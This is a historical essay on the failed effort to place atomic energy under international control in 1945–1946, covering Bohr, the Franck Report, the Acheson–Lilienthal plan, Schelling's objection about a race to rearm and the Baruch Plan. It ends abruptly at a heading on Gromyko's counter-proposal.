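# International control or deterrence: the nuclear choices of 1945–1972 as a precedent for choosing a security system early

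## The atomic bomb in 1945 and the question of who should hold it

In the 1940s, officials and scientists used "international control" to mean placing atomic energy under an international body with real powers. The governments that had won the Second World War discussed such a body between 1945 and 1950 but failed to agree on one. They came to rely instead on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. At the time, the bomb was new, the United States had very few, and nobody knew whether nuclear attack or defence would gain the advantage. Historians and strategists still return to the episode when they ask whether states should commit early to one way of controlling a dangerous technology.

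### Fissile material and its two sources

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a large enough lump of the material, each fission sets off more than one further fission, and the reaction grows exponentially. If every fission caused exactly two more, about eighty rounds of doubling, which take less than a millionth of a second, would split a little under a kilogram of uranium, about the amount that split over Hiroshima. Physicists call material that can sustain this explosive chain reaction fissile material, and obtaining it is the hardest part of making a bomb.

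There are two ways to get the fissile material for a bomb. One is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass. The other way is to breed plutonium in a nuclear reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days. Chemists can then separate the plutonium from the uranium because it is a different element. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

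Both methods also serve peaceful purposes. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators run the uranium through for longer, and any uranium reactor that generates power also produces plutonium. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that a country able to build a reactor for electricity could build one for weapons. A state could therefore promise not to build bombs and still keep most of what it needed to build them. Anyone who wanted reliable control had to decide who would run the mines, enrichment plants and reactors, as well as who would own the weapons.

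### Centralized and pluralistic security

A security architecture is the lasting arrangement that decides who holds dangerous weapons or technology and who prevents their use. The term is modern, but it fits the choice of 1945. Centralized security means that one authority holds or controls the dangerous technology for everyone. The most complete design of this kind was the Atomic Development Authority, a world agency that American advisers proposed in 1946 to own and run all dangerous atomic work. Pluralistic security means that several states hold the means to protect themselves and check one another, as they do under deterrence.

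Some ideas of the time did not fit neatly into either category. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would secure the peace after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, a history of American policy up to July 1945. His plan would have kept the bomb in very few hands and given other countries no say over it.

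Which security system is safer depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology of the time. When defence is easy, many states can hold weapons without tempting one another to strike, but when attack is easy, each has reason to fear the others and the case for a common authority is stronger. Nuclear weapons complicate this, because a country that cannot stop a single incoming bomb may still be able to strike back, and knowing this may deter an attacker. In 1945 hardly anyone believed that a country could stop the bombers, but it was much less clear whether a country that had been bombed could strike back.

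### What was known by 1946 and what was not

General Leslie R. Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In April 1945, three months before the first test, he predicted in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and ultimately perhaps 100,000. The bombs dropped on Japan were near the top of his near-term range. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) gives 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT) for Hiroshima and 21 kilotons for Nagasaki. B-29 bombers flying from the Pacific island of Tinian delivered both bombs, which weighed more than four tonnes each. An atomic war would thus have depended on large aircraft and on air bases within reach of the enemy.

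The size of the American stockpile was a closely guarded secret. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released official figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The table compares the Department of Energy's count (1993) with the higher series that Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for a reference work on historical statistics.

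| Year | Official count of weapons | Official total yield (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official series deserves more weight because it comes from the government that built the weapons. In both series, the monopoly rested on few weapons while diplomats were discussing control, and the stockpile grew steeply later.

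Nobody knew how many bombs a war would take. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago under the physicist James Franck, made an early estimate. It estimated that a bomb of 20,000 tons would destroy about three square miles of a city, and that an enemy could cripple the United States by destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each. By that measure, even the fifty bombs of 1948 would not have crippled a country like the United States, though they could have killed a great many people.

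Nobody knew in 1945 whether enough of a country's bombers would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Strategists later called this ability a secure second strike. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, observe that once a state has it, further bombs add little strategic value. This is clear in hindsight, but a planner in 1945 could just as reasonably have expected the advantage to go to whoever had the most bombs, or to whoever struck first.

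The technology was also changing. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had considered a far more powerful weapon that would fuse light nuclei, but had no workable design. Germany's V-2 rocket had carried a warhead of about a tonne some 300 kilometres, too small a load and too short a range for an atomic attack between continents. Yet Franck and colleagues expected bombs weighing less than a ton within ten years, each able to destroy more than ten square miles. If they were right, the four-tonne bomb and the B-29 would be temporary, and any settlement based on them might soon be out of date.

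### The case for acting early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the question of control with Churchill in May 1944 and with President Franklin Roosevelt that August, about a year before the bomb existed. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project in England. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) made public the memoranda that set out his reasoning.

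Bohr reasoned that any lead would be temporary, because the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the active materials. Without agreement on control, he wrote, a passing advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". Ordinary treaty promises would not be enough, because a rival could prepare in secret. States would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another, and they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security. Bohr thought such openness would build trust, and that supervision was technically feasible because making the active materials takes special and conspicuous effort.

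Bohr therefore argued for speed. The Allies were still fighting a common enemy, and the side with the lead would risk little by making an offer before the weapon was finished. In March 1945 he added that if the Americans and British waited until competing programmes were well advanced, their approach would look like coercion, to which no great nation would submit. The opening talks needed only to ask each government what it would do if the known physics led where it seemed to lead, without handing over designs. Bohr expected the answers to show who was sincere.

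The weak point of Bohr's proposal was his confidence that the other powers would welcome the invitation, because he had no evidence about Joseph Stalin's intentions. However, the secret his critics wanted to keep was already leaking. According to the Department of Energy's history, Stalin knew of the project through espionage before President Harry Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam in July 1945. Silence had therefore lost the Americans some Soviet trust without keeping the project secret.

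Bohr persuaded neither Roosevelt nor Churchill. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control was "not accepted" and that the matter should stay secret. Churchill later sent Washington a photographic copy of their note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, describes a president more worried about security than about Bohr's proposal, who asked whether Bohr was trusted. Even Bush seems to have misread the plan, because he appears to say that Bohr wanted an Anglo-American peace enforced with the bomb, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written.

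Bush nevertheless reached a similar conclusion about how long the American monopoly would last. He and James Conant, a chemist and fellow administrator, estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and they recommended free exchange of scientific information under an international organization with access to every laboratory and plant. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years. Much of the policy dispute came from this difference, since Groves's estimate made the monopoly an asset to exploit, whereas Bush expected it to end before it could bring much advantage.

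In June 1945 the Chicago scientists considered the alternatives to international control and rejected them. Franck and colleagues argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic science was common knowledge. The Americans could not buy up the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union was too large to lack ore of its own. A bigger arsenal would not make the United States safe either, because a weaker enemy might strike first for fear of falling behind. That enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities in advance, while the United States would have to retaliate by air against a more dispersed opponent. Without an agreement, the only protection the scientists saw was to scatter American industry and population across the country.

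The Franck Report estimated that, once the bomb became public, rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. It therefore opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested a demonstration on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because each year of delay would lengthen its lead. Both arguments opposed surprise use, but the first assumed that control was still possible.

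Franck and colleagues also described three ways control might work, each with a drawback. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough for bombs, but that would rule out nuclear power. They could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium, which would require far more trust. Or states could agree to denature fissile material, mixing it with other isotopes so that it still worked in power plants but not in bombs. Franck and colleagues estimated that a state would need two or three years to develop a way to reverse the mixing, so denaturing would give other states warning, but a state that broke the agreement could still eventually get a bomb.

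Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, moved towards international control more slowly. In April 1945 he warned Truman that the American monopoly would not last indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). At Potsdam in July he doubted that any control body that included a police state could work. On 11 September he gave up the idea of using the bomb to pressure Moscow into political change, because he now expected this to cause resentment and a desperate secret arms race (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*).

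Henry Stimson proposed that the United States talk to Britain and then go directly to the Soviet Union. Washington would offer to stop work on the bomb if the other two did the same, and to impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of all. Whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered less to him than whether they would by then be willing partners. He admitted that they might abuse American good faith and get the bomb a little sooner, but he thought this risk smaller than that of negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He also warned against starting in an assembly of many nations, because the Soviets would not take its loose debates seriously.

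The cabinet discussed Stimson's plan on 21 September, his last day in office, but got stuck on whether to share atomic secrets, which was not the plan's main point. Patterson, the acting secretary of war, backed Stimson in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb the property of the American people. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* reports that in polls that month, some 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred to use the American monopoly as diplomatic leverage, but at a foreign ministers' conference in London he found that it did not move the Soviets.

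### The Agreed Declaration and the UN commission

With a British visit approaching, Byrnes asked Bush on 3 November to write a policy. Bush proposed three stages: open laboratories, then an exchange of industrial information with inspection, then a commitment by all nations to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. He wanted the negotiations held in the United Nations, which Stimson had not wanted. Byrnes liked this because it spared him from dealing directly with Moscow on matters of substance.

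Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued the Agreed Declaration on 15 November 1945. They called for international action because atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown," there could be "no adequate military defense" against them, and no single nation could keep a monopoly on them (Truman Library, 1945).

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), the advisers who drafted the American plan for control, examined each claim a few months later in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They found little dispute about the first two, though they allowed for surprises in the distant future of weapons technology. They called the claim about monopoly perhaps the most controversial, because some people held that no other country had the knowledge or industry to repeat the American achievement. They answered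 that the basic science was known worldwide, that every country wanted this kind of industry for its own prosperity, and that the incentive to build a bomb was overwhelming. They were soon proved right when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The three reasons alone are not enough to make the case for international control. If defence is impossible and several states will have the bomb, each might deter the others by threatening to retaliate, as the economist Jacob Viner and the strategist Bernard Brodie soon argued. To prefer control, one also had to believe that retaliation was unreliable, as Franck and colleagues did, and that control could work. The three leaders acknowledged that no system of safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to detect diversion to weapons, could by itself guarantee that a determined aggressor would not build a bomb. They also acknowledged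 that military and industrial production used much the same methods, so they would withhold practical industrial information until enforceable safeguards existed.

Truman, Attlee and King asked the United Nations to create a commission to extend the exchange of basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals, and devise safeguards to protect states that complied. Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Stalin agreed to the commission. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting, according to the record of its resolution *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). The resolution gave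 the commission the same four tasks.

The new UN Atomic Energy Commission had one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus one from Canada. According to the summary *Atomic Energy Commission*, it reported to the Council, which approved its rules and could issue it directives. Each of the Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto the commission's proposals in the Council.

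## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan: one authority to own the dangerous work

The United States began preparing its position before the General Assembly voted to create the commission. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to study the safeguards the American government would need. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired it. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John J. McCloy, a lawyer who had been assistant secretary of war. At its first meeting the committee concluded that safeguards could be judged only as part of a plan, and that the commission would look to the United States to propose one. The committee wanted people who could spend most of their time writing the plan, so on 23 January it appointed a board of five consultants.

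### Five consultants and seven weeks

David Lilienthal, who chaired the board, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Their report, signed on 16 March, soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

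The report opens with the board's account of how its five members came to agree. Barnard and colleagues recalled that they were far apart at first and expected to list the strengths and weaknesses of several schemes without recommending any. They toured Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, and Los Alamos, and spent days questioning scientists, engineers and geologists. After about a month they agreed that a plan was possible and agreed on its essentials. Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with them before sending the final text to Byrnes on 17 March, and the State Department published it on 28 March. Byrnes presented it as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

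The board believed that anyone who studied the same facts for long enough would reach a similar view, but the evidence for this was thin. The same government had picked all five members, and four of them held senior posts in large organizations of the kind they ended up proposing. They also relied heavily on Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's history, the others followed his lead in putting the Atomic Development Authority at the centre of the plan, and Summerscales calls him the report's primary author. Their agreement shows that Oppenheimer's case could persuade practical executives, but it did not indicate how officials in Moscow would react.

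### Why the board rejected inspection alone

Most people who thought about control in 1945 imagined a treaty in which states promised not to build bombs and international inspectors checked that they kept the promise. The board began with this idea too, but unanimously rejected it.

Barnard and colleagues started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. If nations run their own reactors and enrichment plants, only their promises keep the fissile material out of bombs. Every government then has to ask whether its rivals are cheating, and a wrong answer might be disastrous because a secretly built bomb could be used without warning. Even a government that signed in good faith could therefore start a secret programme just because it suspected another of doing so. The board thought this rivalry would defeat any inspection system, however good its technical methods.

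Inspection also posed serious technical difficulties. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and they would need to understand each plant as well as its operators did. The board doubted that people who only inspected could keep up with the science. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were easy to find because they were huge and used so much power, but enrichment did not inherently require such large plants. If a country invented a more compact process, inspectors who did no research of their own would not know what to look for.

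The board also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. A diffusion plant enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes slightly faster. The inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. The board did not say who had made the estimate, and 300 people is not many for governments that had just fought a world war. The stronger part of the objection was that the inspectors would be foreigners with legal immunities, prying into industrial secrets and treating their hosts as possible liars. The board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later an official would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and a local incident would become a quarrel between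 governments.

Finally, the board doubted that inspection alone would attract able people. It called the motive the job offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task" and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. It thought an organization that also built reactors and did research would be more like the young airlines, which attracted able people because they were growing. This was a guess from analogy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later did find technical staff willing to inspect plants owned by others.

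The board still regarded inspection as vital. It wanted to change who owned the plants so that inspectors would have fewer and simpler things to check.

### The line between safe and dangerous activities

The board looked for the smallest set of activities that the Authority had to control. A complete international monopoly on atomic energy would have been the simplest way to remove national rivalry, but the board thought it would fail for some of the same reasons as inspection. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that such a monopoly "would be hard to live under", that its restrictions would irritate people and encourage deceit, and that governments might in time stop supporting it. The board also worried that an organization with no outside competitors would become inbred and bureaucratic.

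The board thought such a set existed because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is slightly more abundant and can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. If fissile material could be made from clay or iron, as one high official had reportedly predicted, nobody could hope to control the supply. The board did not rule out surprises in the physics, but it wanted arrangements that would probably stay valid for the next decade or two and that the Authority could then extend.

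The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. These were getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning it into a weapon. By this definition a uranium mine was dangerous, even though its owner would still need vast factories to make a bomb. An installation was clearly safe if its material was denatured and too small in quantity for a bomb, and if it produced little new fissile material. If the material was denatured or small in quantity, but not both, the installation might still count as safe with some supervision.

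| Activity | Who would do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Nations and private groups | No reason to limit it on grounds of safety |
| Small research reactors with denatured material | Nations, under licence | Too little material, and too little power to make much more |
| Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts burning denatured material | Nations, under licence and some supervision | Slow and conspicuous to convert to weapons |
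| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Can produce bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority | Can produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Too dangerous to leave to national rivalry |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because a licensed power reactor could not make its own fuel and the Authority's reactors would have to make it first. The board estimated that every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt generated in a dangerous one. A plutonium-producing reactor splits roughly one nucleus for each plutonium nucleus it makes, and that plutonium nucleus releases a similar amount of energy when it splits in the power reactor. If atomic power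 became a large industry, the Authority would therefore generate about half of the power. The first licences for power reactors were also several years away, because the Authority would need to build up a stock of denatured fuel.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the board's case for classing some activities as safe. The board acknowledged that a state could remove the denaturant, although this would take complex installations and considerable engineering skill, and that better bomb designs might one day use denatured material directly. Newspaper readers seem to have missed these qualifications. On 9 April 1946 the State Department reported that Groves had called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to clear up public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could give. The board did not regard any boundary between safe and dangerous activities as permanent, and the Authority's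 duties would include reclassifying activities as knowledge changed. The board left open how the Authority would take back a reactor that it had licensed as safe and later judged dangerous.

### What the Authority would do

The Authority's first task was to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. Wherever these metals occurred in useful quantities, it would own them or control them through leases. Its geologists would survey continuously for new deposits, and it alone would run the mines and refineries. The board thought this was practical because geologists believed that rich deposits formed only under special conditions, which limited the areas to survey. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, stresses how much this control mattered to the design, because a country with no uranium cannot make a bomb, however much it knows. Controlling the ore therefore made secrecy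 less important.

The Authority would also own and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State. It would do research on bombs as well. Barnard and colleagues argued that a body that had stopped studying explosives could not tell which activities were dangerous, and that a general ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone ignorant of how the weapons might develop.

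Nations would lease their fissile material from the Authority. A government that wanted a reactor would submit a design, and the Authority's engineers would check it and suggest improvements. They might require iron or lead parts that nobody could remove, and would allow no space where an operator could insert uranium or thorium to breed fissile material. The Authority would then license the reactor and supply denatured fuel. Because a reactor uses up its fuel, the operator would have to come back for more.

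Leasing solved part of the inspection problem. The lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the reactor, where their main job would be to give technical help. The board expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspections and cause less offence. If the Authority suspected illegal work somewhere it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority's staff in. The board admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions. The most important is what would happen if the government refused.

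The five were least specific about how to govern the Authority. They suggested that a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. They left later negotiators to decide how to compensate the owners of mines, which mines to work when not all were needed, and how to price the electricity from the Authority's reactors. They did suggest that countries might bid for licensed power plants. These questions would have mattered a great deal to a government thinking of signing, since the Authority would own important industries on its territory and perhaps supply part of its power.

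### Making the activity illegal, whatever its purpose

Under a treaty that only banned bombs, the owner of a uranium mine could claim that the ore was for power stations, and inspectors would have to follow it through refineries and reactors to check. Under the board's plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened. The same applied to plutonium reactors and enrichment plants. Barnard and colleagues compared the discovery of such a site to a red light, because nobody would have to wait for proof of how the owner meant to use the product.

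Under this rule, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, which was the hardest part of their work. Secrecy would also be harder, since a state would have to hide an entire industry instead of diverting material from a legal one. The board accepted that a state might conceal a single mine or plant, but argued that a programme large enough to matter would involve so many unusual undertakings, from the ore to the finished bomb, that other countries could not fail to notice it.

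The argument holds only if someone is near enough to notice a violation. The Authority's geologists would need to enter every country and to return whenever new knowledge gave them reason to look again. The board hoped that this need for access would shrink as surveys ruled out one region after another. At the start, however, the plan required the Soviet Union, a large and secretive state, to let foreign experts search its territory for minerals. Without that access, violations might stay hidden even though the rule was clear.

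### What a state would gain by seizing the plants

The Authority would have no army that could defend a reactor against the country in which it stood. The board thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token, so it proposed spreading the plants and the stocks of fissile material among nations so that no country would gain much by seizing its share. The board wanted this distribution written into the Authority's charter, and thought it should determine where the dangerous reactors went, even if another site needed the electricity more. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that, at the time, all the large plants were in the United States, and other countries had to rely on American good intentions or build their own.

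Suppose the Authority has run plants in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for some years, and Soviet troops seize the plants on Soviet soil. The staff come from many countries, so the world learns of it at once. The Soviet government now has reactors and enrichment plants, but the board intended stocks of fissile material to be as small as was economically sensible and mostly denatured or at low concentration. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that it would take a year or more after such a seizure to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. In that time the American and British governments can take over the plants on their own territory and begin the same work. They can also negotiate, or attack with ordinary forces before the first Soviet bomb is ready.

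This is a form of deterrence, because the Soviet government would expect its rivals to respond and so would have less reason to seize the plants. The threat is the rivals' ability to build bombs, since no government would have any ready to use.

A country with only a licensed power reactor would need longer. It would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the board estimated that it might take two or three years to make a small number of bombs from the material in one such reactor. A state with Authority plants on its soil could respond well before then. But if a large power seized the Authority plants on its soil, a neighbour with only a leased reactor would be a year or two behind. The board promised that no *major* power need feel insecure, but the strategic balance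 would have protected smaller countries only if a larger one was willing to act on their behalf.

### Schelling and the race to rearm

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described a new approach to arms control that was based on deterrence and aimed to strengthen the ability to retaliate. In a 1962 article on deterrence under total disarmament, Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of deterrence, raised an objection that applies directly to this part of the plan. Disarmed states would still know how to make weapons, so in a crisis they might race to rearm. If the winner of the race could then win the war, each side would have a reason to start early, and an even stronger reason if it thought the other was about to start.

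The board's balance would mean that each large power needed about the same time to build a bomb, but it could not make them all start at once. Suppose that every country needs twelve months to produce its first bombs and that, after a seizure, the others take two months to agree on what has happened and to act. The first country to move would then have the only bombs for two months. The Authority's plants would be few, large and in known locations, so that country might use its first bombs to destroy the plants where its rivals were about to finish theirs. No country would have a secure second strike, and the first to move might escape retaliation altogether.

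The clear rule about illegal activities does not help here and may make matters worse. A government might seize the plants on its soil only because it feared that a neighbour was about to seize its own. Because the rule applies whatever the purpose, this precaution would look the same as aggression, and the neighbour would have good reason to respond in kind. A crisis could destroy the Authority even if no government wanted to attack anyone.

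The first reply to Schelling's objection is that the alternative had the same problem. Two countries with small arsenals of ready bombs also have reason to strike first, and they might have only hours to decide. Under the board's plan, governments would have a year or more at the start of a crisis to talk, reverse a seizure or use ordinary military force. If all of that failed, they would face the same competition as they would have without a plan.

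A second reply depends on the weapons of the time. Franck and colleagues' estimate implied that an enemy would need more than a hundred bombs to cripple the United States. A two-month lead might yield a handful of bombs, too few to defeat a large country unless they hit its plants. This reply was reasonable in 1946, but it became much weaker once a single bomb could destroy a whole city.

Third, the danger depends partly on the Authority's own choices. It could keep stocks smaller, place plants further apart, or avoid designs that were quick to convert. Governments could also agree beforehand to take over their plants immediately if another state seized its own, which would shorten the delay that gives the first mover its advantage. Schelling thought disarmament could be stable, but only if states had made it unprofitable to be the first to rearm. The board had the same aim when it spread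 the plants among nations, but it never asked how a race to rearm would go once it had begun. The objection therefore shows a serious gap in the plan, but it does not show that deterrence with ready weapons was safer, particularly in the years before either side had a secure second strike.

### The transition from the American monopoly

None of these protections would exist on the first day. The board divided the transition into a period of negotiation, ending when the nations ratified a charter, and a period in which the Authority would take up its work in steps. The plan itself determined the order of some steps. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it, and the Authority could also set up laboratories and license small research reactors early on. Governments would negotiate the timing of other steps, including the transfer of Oak Ridge, Hanford,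 Los Alamos and the American bombs. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work.

Barnard and colleagues proposed to release American information on a similar schedule. The UN commission would get enough theory at the start to understand the problem. More scientific knowledge would follow once the Authority existed, industrial methods when it began to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the last stage. To judge how much the first release would give away, they compared it with a secret list from December 1945, in which a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted classified information into three groups. The first group was for immediate publication, the second for eventual publication and the third for continued secrecy unless effective international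 control existed. The commission would need some facts from the first group and about a third of the items in the second, but nothing from the third.

Acheson's committee estimated how much time this early disclosure might save a rival. If a country already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years, the information might shorten its programme "by as much as a year". For a slower programme the difference would be negligible. The board was less sure, and thought the disclosure might save no time or might save a year or so. It believed no one could give a reliable figure without knowing the rival's plans.

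In practice the loss was probably smaller, because Soviet spies had already obtained information from Los Alamos. The committee also misjudged the timing. It seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could manage a five-year programme, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb about three years and five months after the committee signed its letter. This doubt made American secrets look more valuable, and a slow transition look safer, than they were.

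The board told American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point, because the plants and bombs would still be on American soil. This was one of its six conditions for an acceptable plan, and it probably helped to win over cautious men such as Groves. But foreign geologists would search Soviet territory in the first stage, while the Americans would keep their weapons until a later one. Moscow and Washington were most likely to disagree about this schedule, and the board expected it to decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but left it to the negotiators.

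### No penalties

The board specified no punishment for a state that broke the rules. It wrote that warnings should come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action, and that a seizure would leave them free to take countermeasures. It did not say what they should do, who would decide whether a violation had occurred, or whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto a response.

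Summerscales explains this by the plan's philosophy, which relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. There is also a practical argument for it. The only penalty that could stop a great power from building bombs was war or the threat of it, and a treaty clause would not make other states more willing to fight. Those states needed time and clear evidence, which the plan would give them.

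The argument against the omission is that states do not always use the time they have. In 1935 Germany openly renounced the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces, and no other country used force to stop it. Without a commitment made in advance, governments might spend much of the board's year of warning debating whether to respond, and a state planning a seizure could count on that. The delay would also lengthen that state's head start, which is what makes a race to rearm dangerous. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American plan to the United Nations, thought the omission was a serious fault and added penalties that no country could veto.

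## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet counter-proposal and the failure of the talks

In March 1946 Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, as a representative whom Congress and conservatives would trust. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Truman also gave him the power to make policy, and soon regretted it. Baruch's advisers were friends and associates who knew little about atomic matters. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, and by June he had turned the consultants' design into a tougher proposal, which became official American policy.

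### The speech of 14 June 1946

Baruch presented the proposal at the opening session of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. He kept the Atomic Development Authority from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, along with its control of dangerous work.

Later writers disagree about who would have owned the mines under Baruch's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, whereas *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an Authority that would have owned every uranium mine. Baruch said that the Authority should bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and that the form of control would depend on local conditions. This wording allowed private ownership,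 which the consultants' plan had not.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. He listed five offences, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence, and wanted governments to agree on the penalties in advance. Zaidi and Dafoe take his demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" to include the possibility of atomic attack. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for an atomic offence. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, reported in a cable home (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*) that Baruch stressed he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this one problem.

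The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working and the penalties were in force. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had under the terms of the treaty, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch offered no dates for these steps, and said that a country needed more than words to reassure it before it gave up a winning weapon.

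### The quarrel over the veto

Time magazine's *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the chamber but a good deal of private criticism of the veto clause among the delegates. Some Americans, including Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the clause was pointless because if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made a similar argument in a letter that became public in September 1946. Once a state had broken the treaty, he wrote, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war.

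These critics were right about a deliberate violation by a great power, which only war or the threat of it could stop. The clause might have mattered more in lesser cases, such as a blocked inspection or an unlicensed laboratory, where governments would hesitate to act without a collective decision. But Baruch presented it mainly as a way to punish great powers, the purpose for which it was least useful. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he also left himself little room to compromise by telling the American public so often how important the clause was.

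The Soviet government had a practical reason to object. It was usually in a small minority at the United Nations, and without a veto, countries friendly to the United States could declare it an offender by majority vote. Baruch was therefore asking Moscow to give up its main legal protection there in return for a promise of enforcement that would depend on the great powers' willingness to fight.

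### Gromyko's proposal of 19 June

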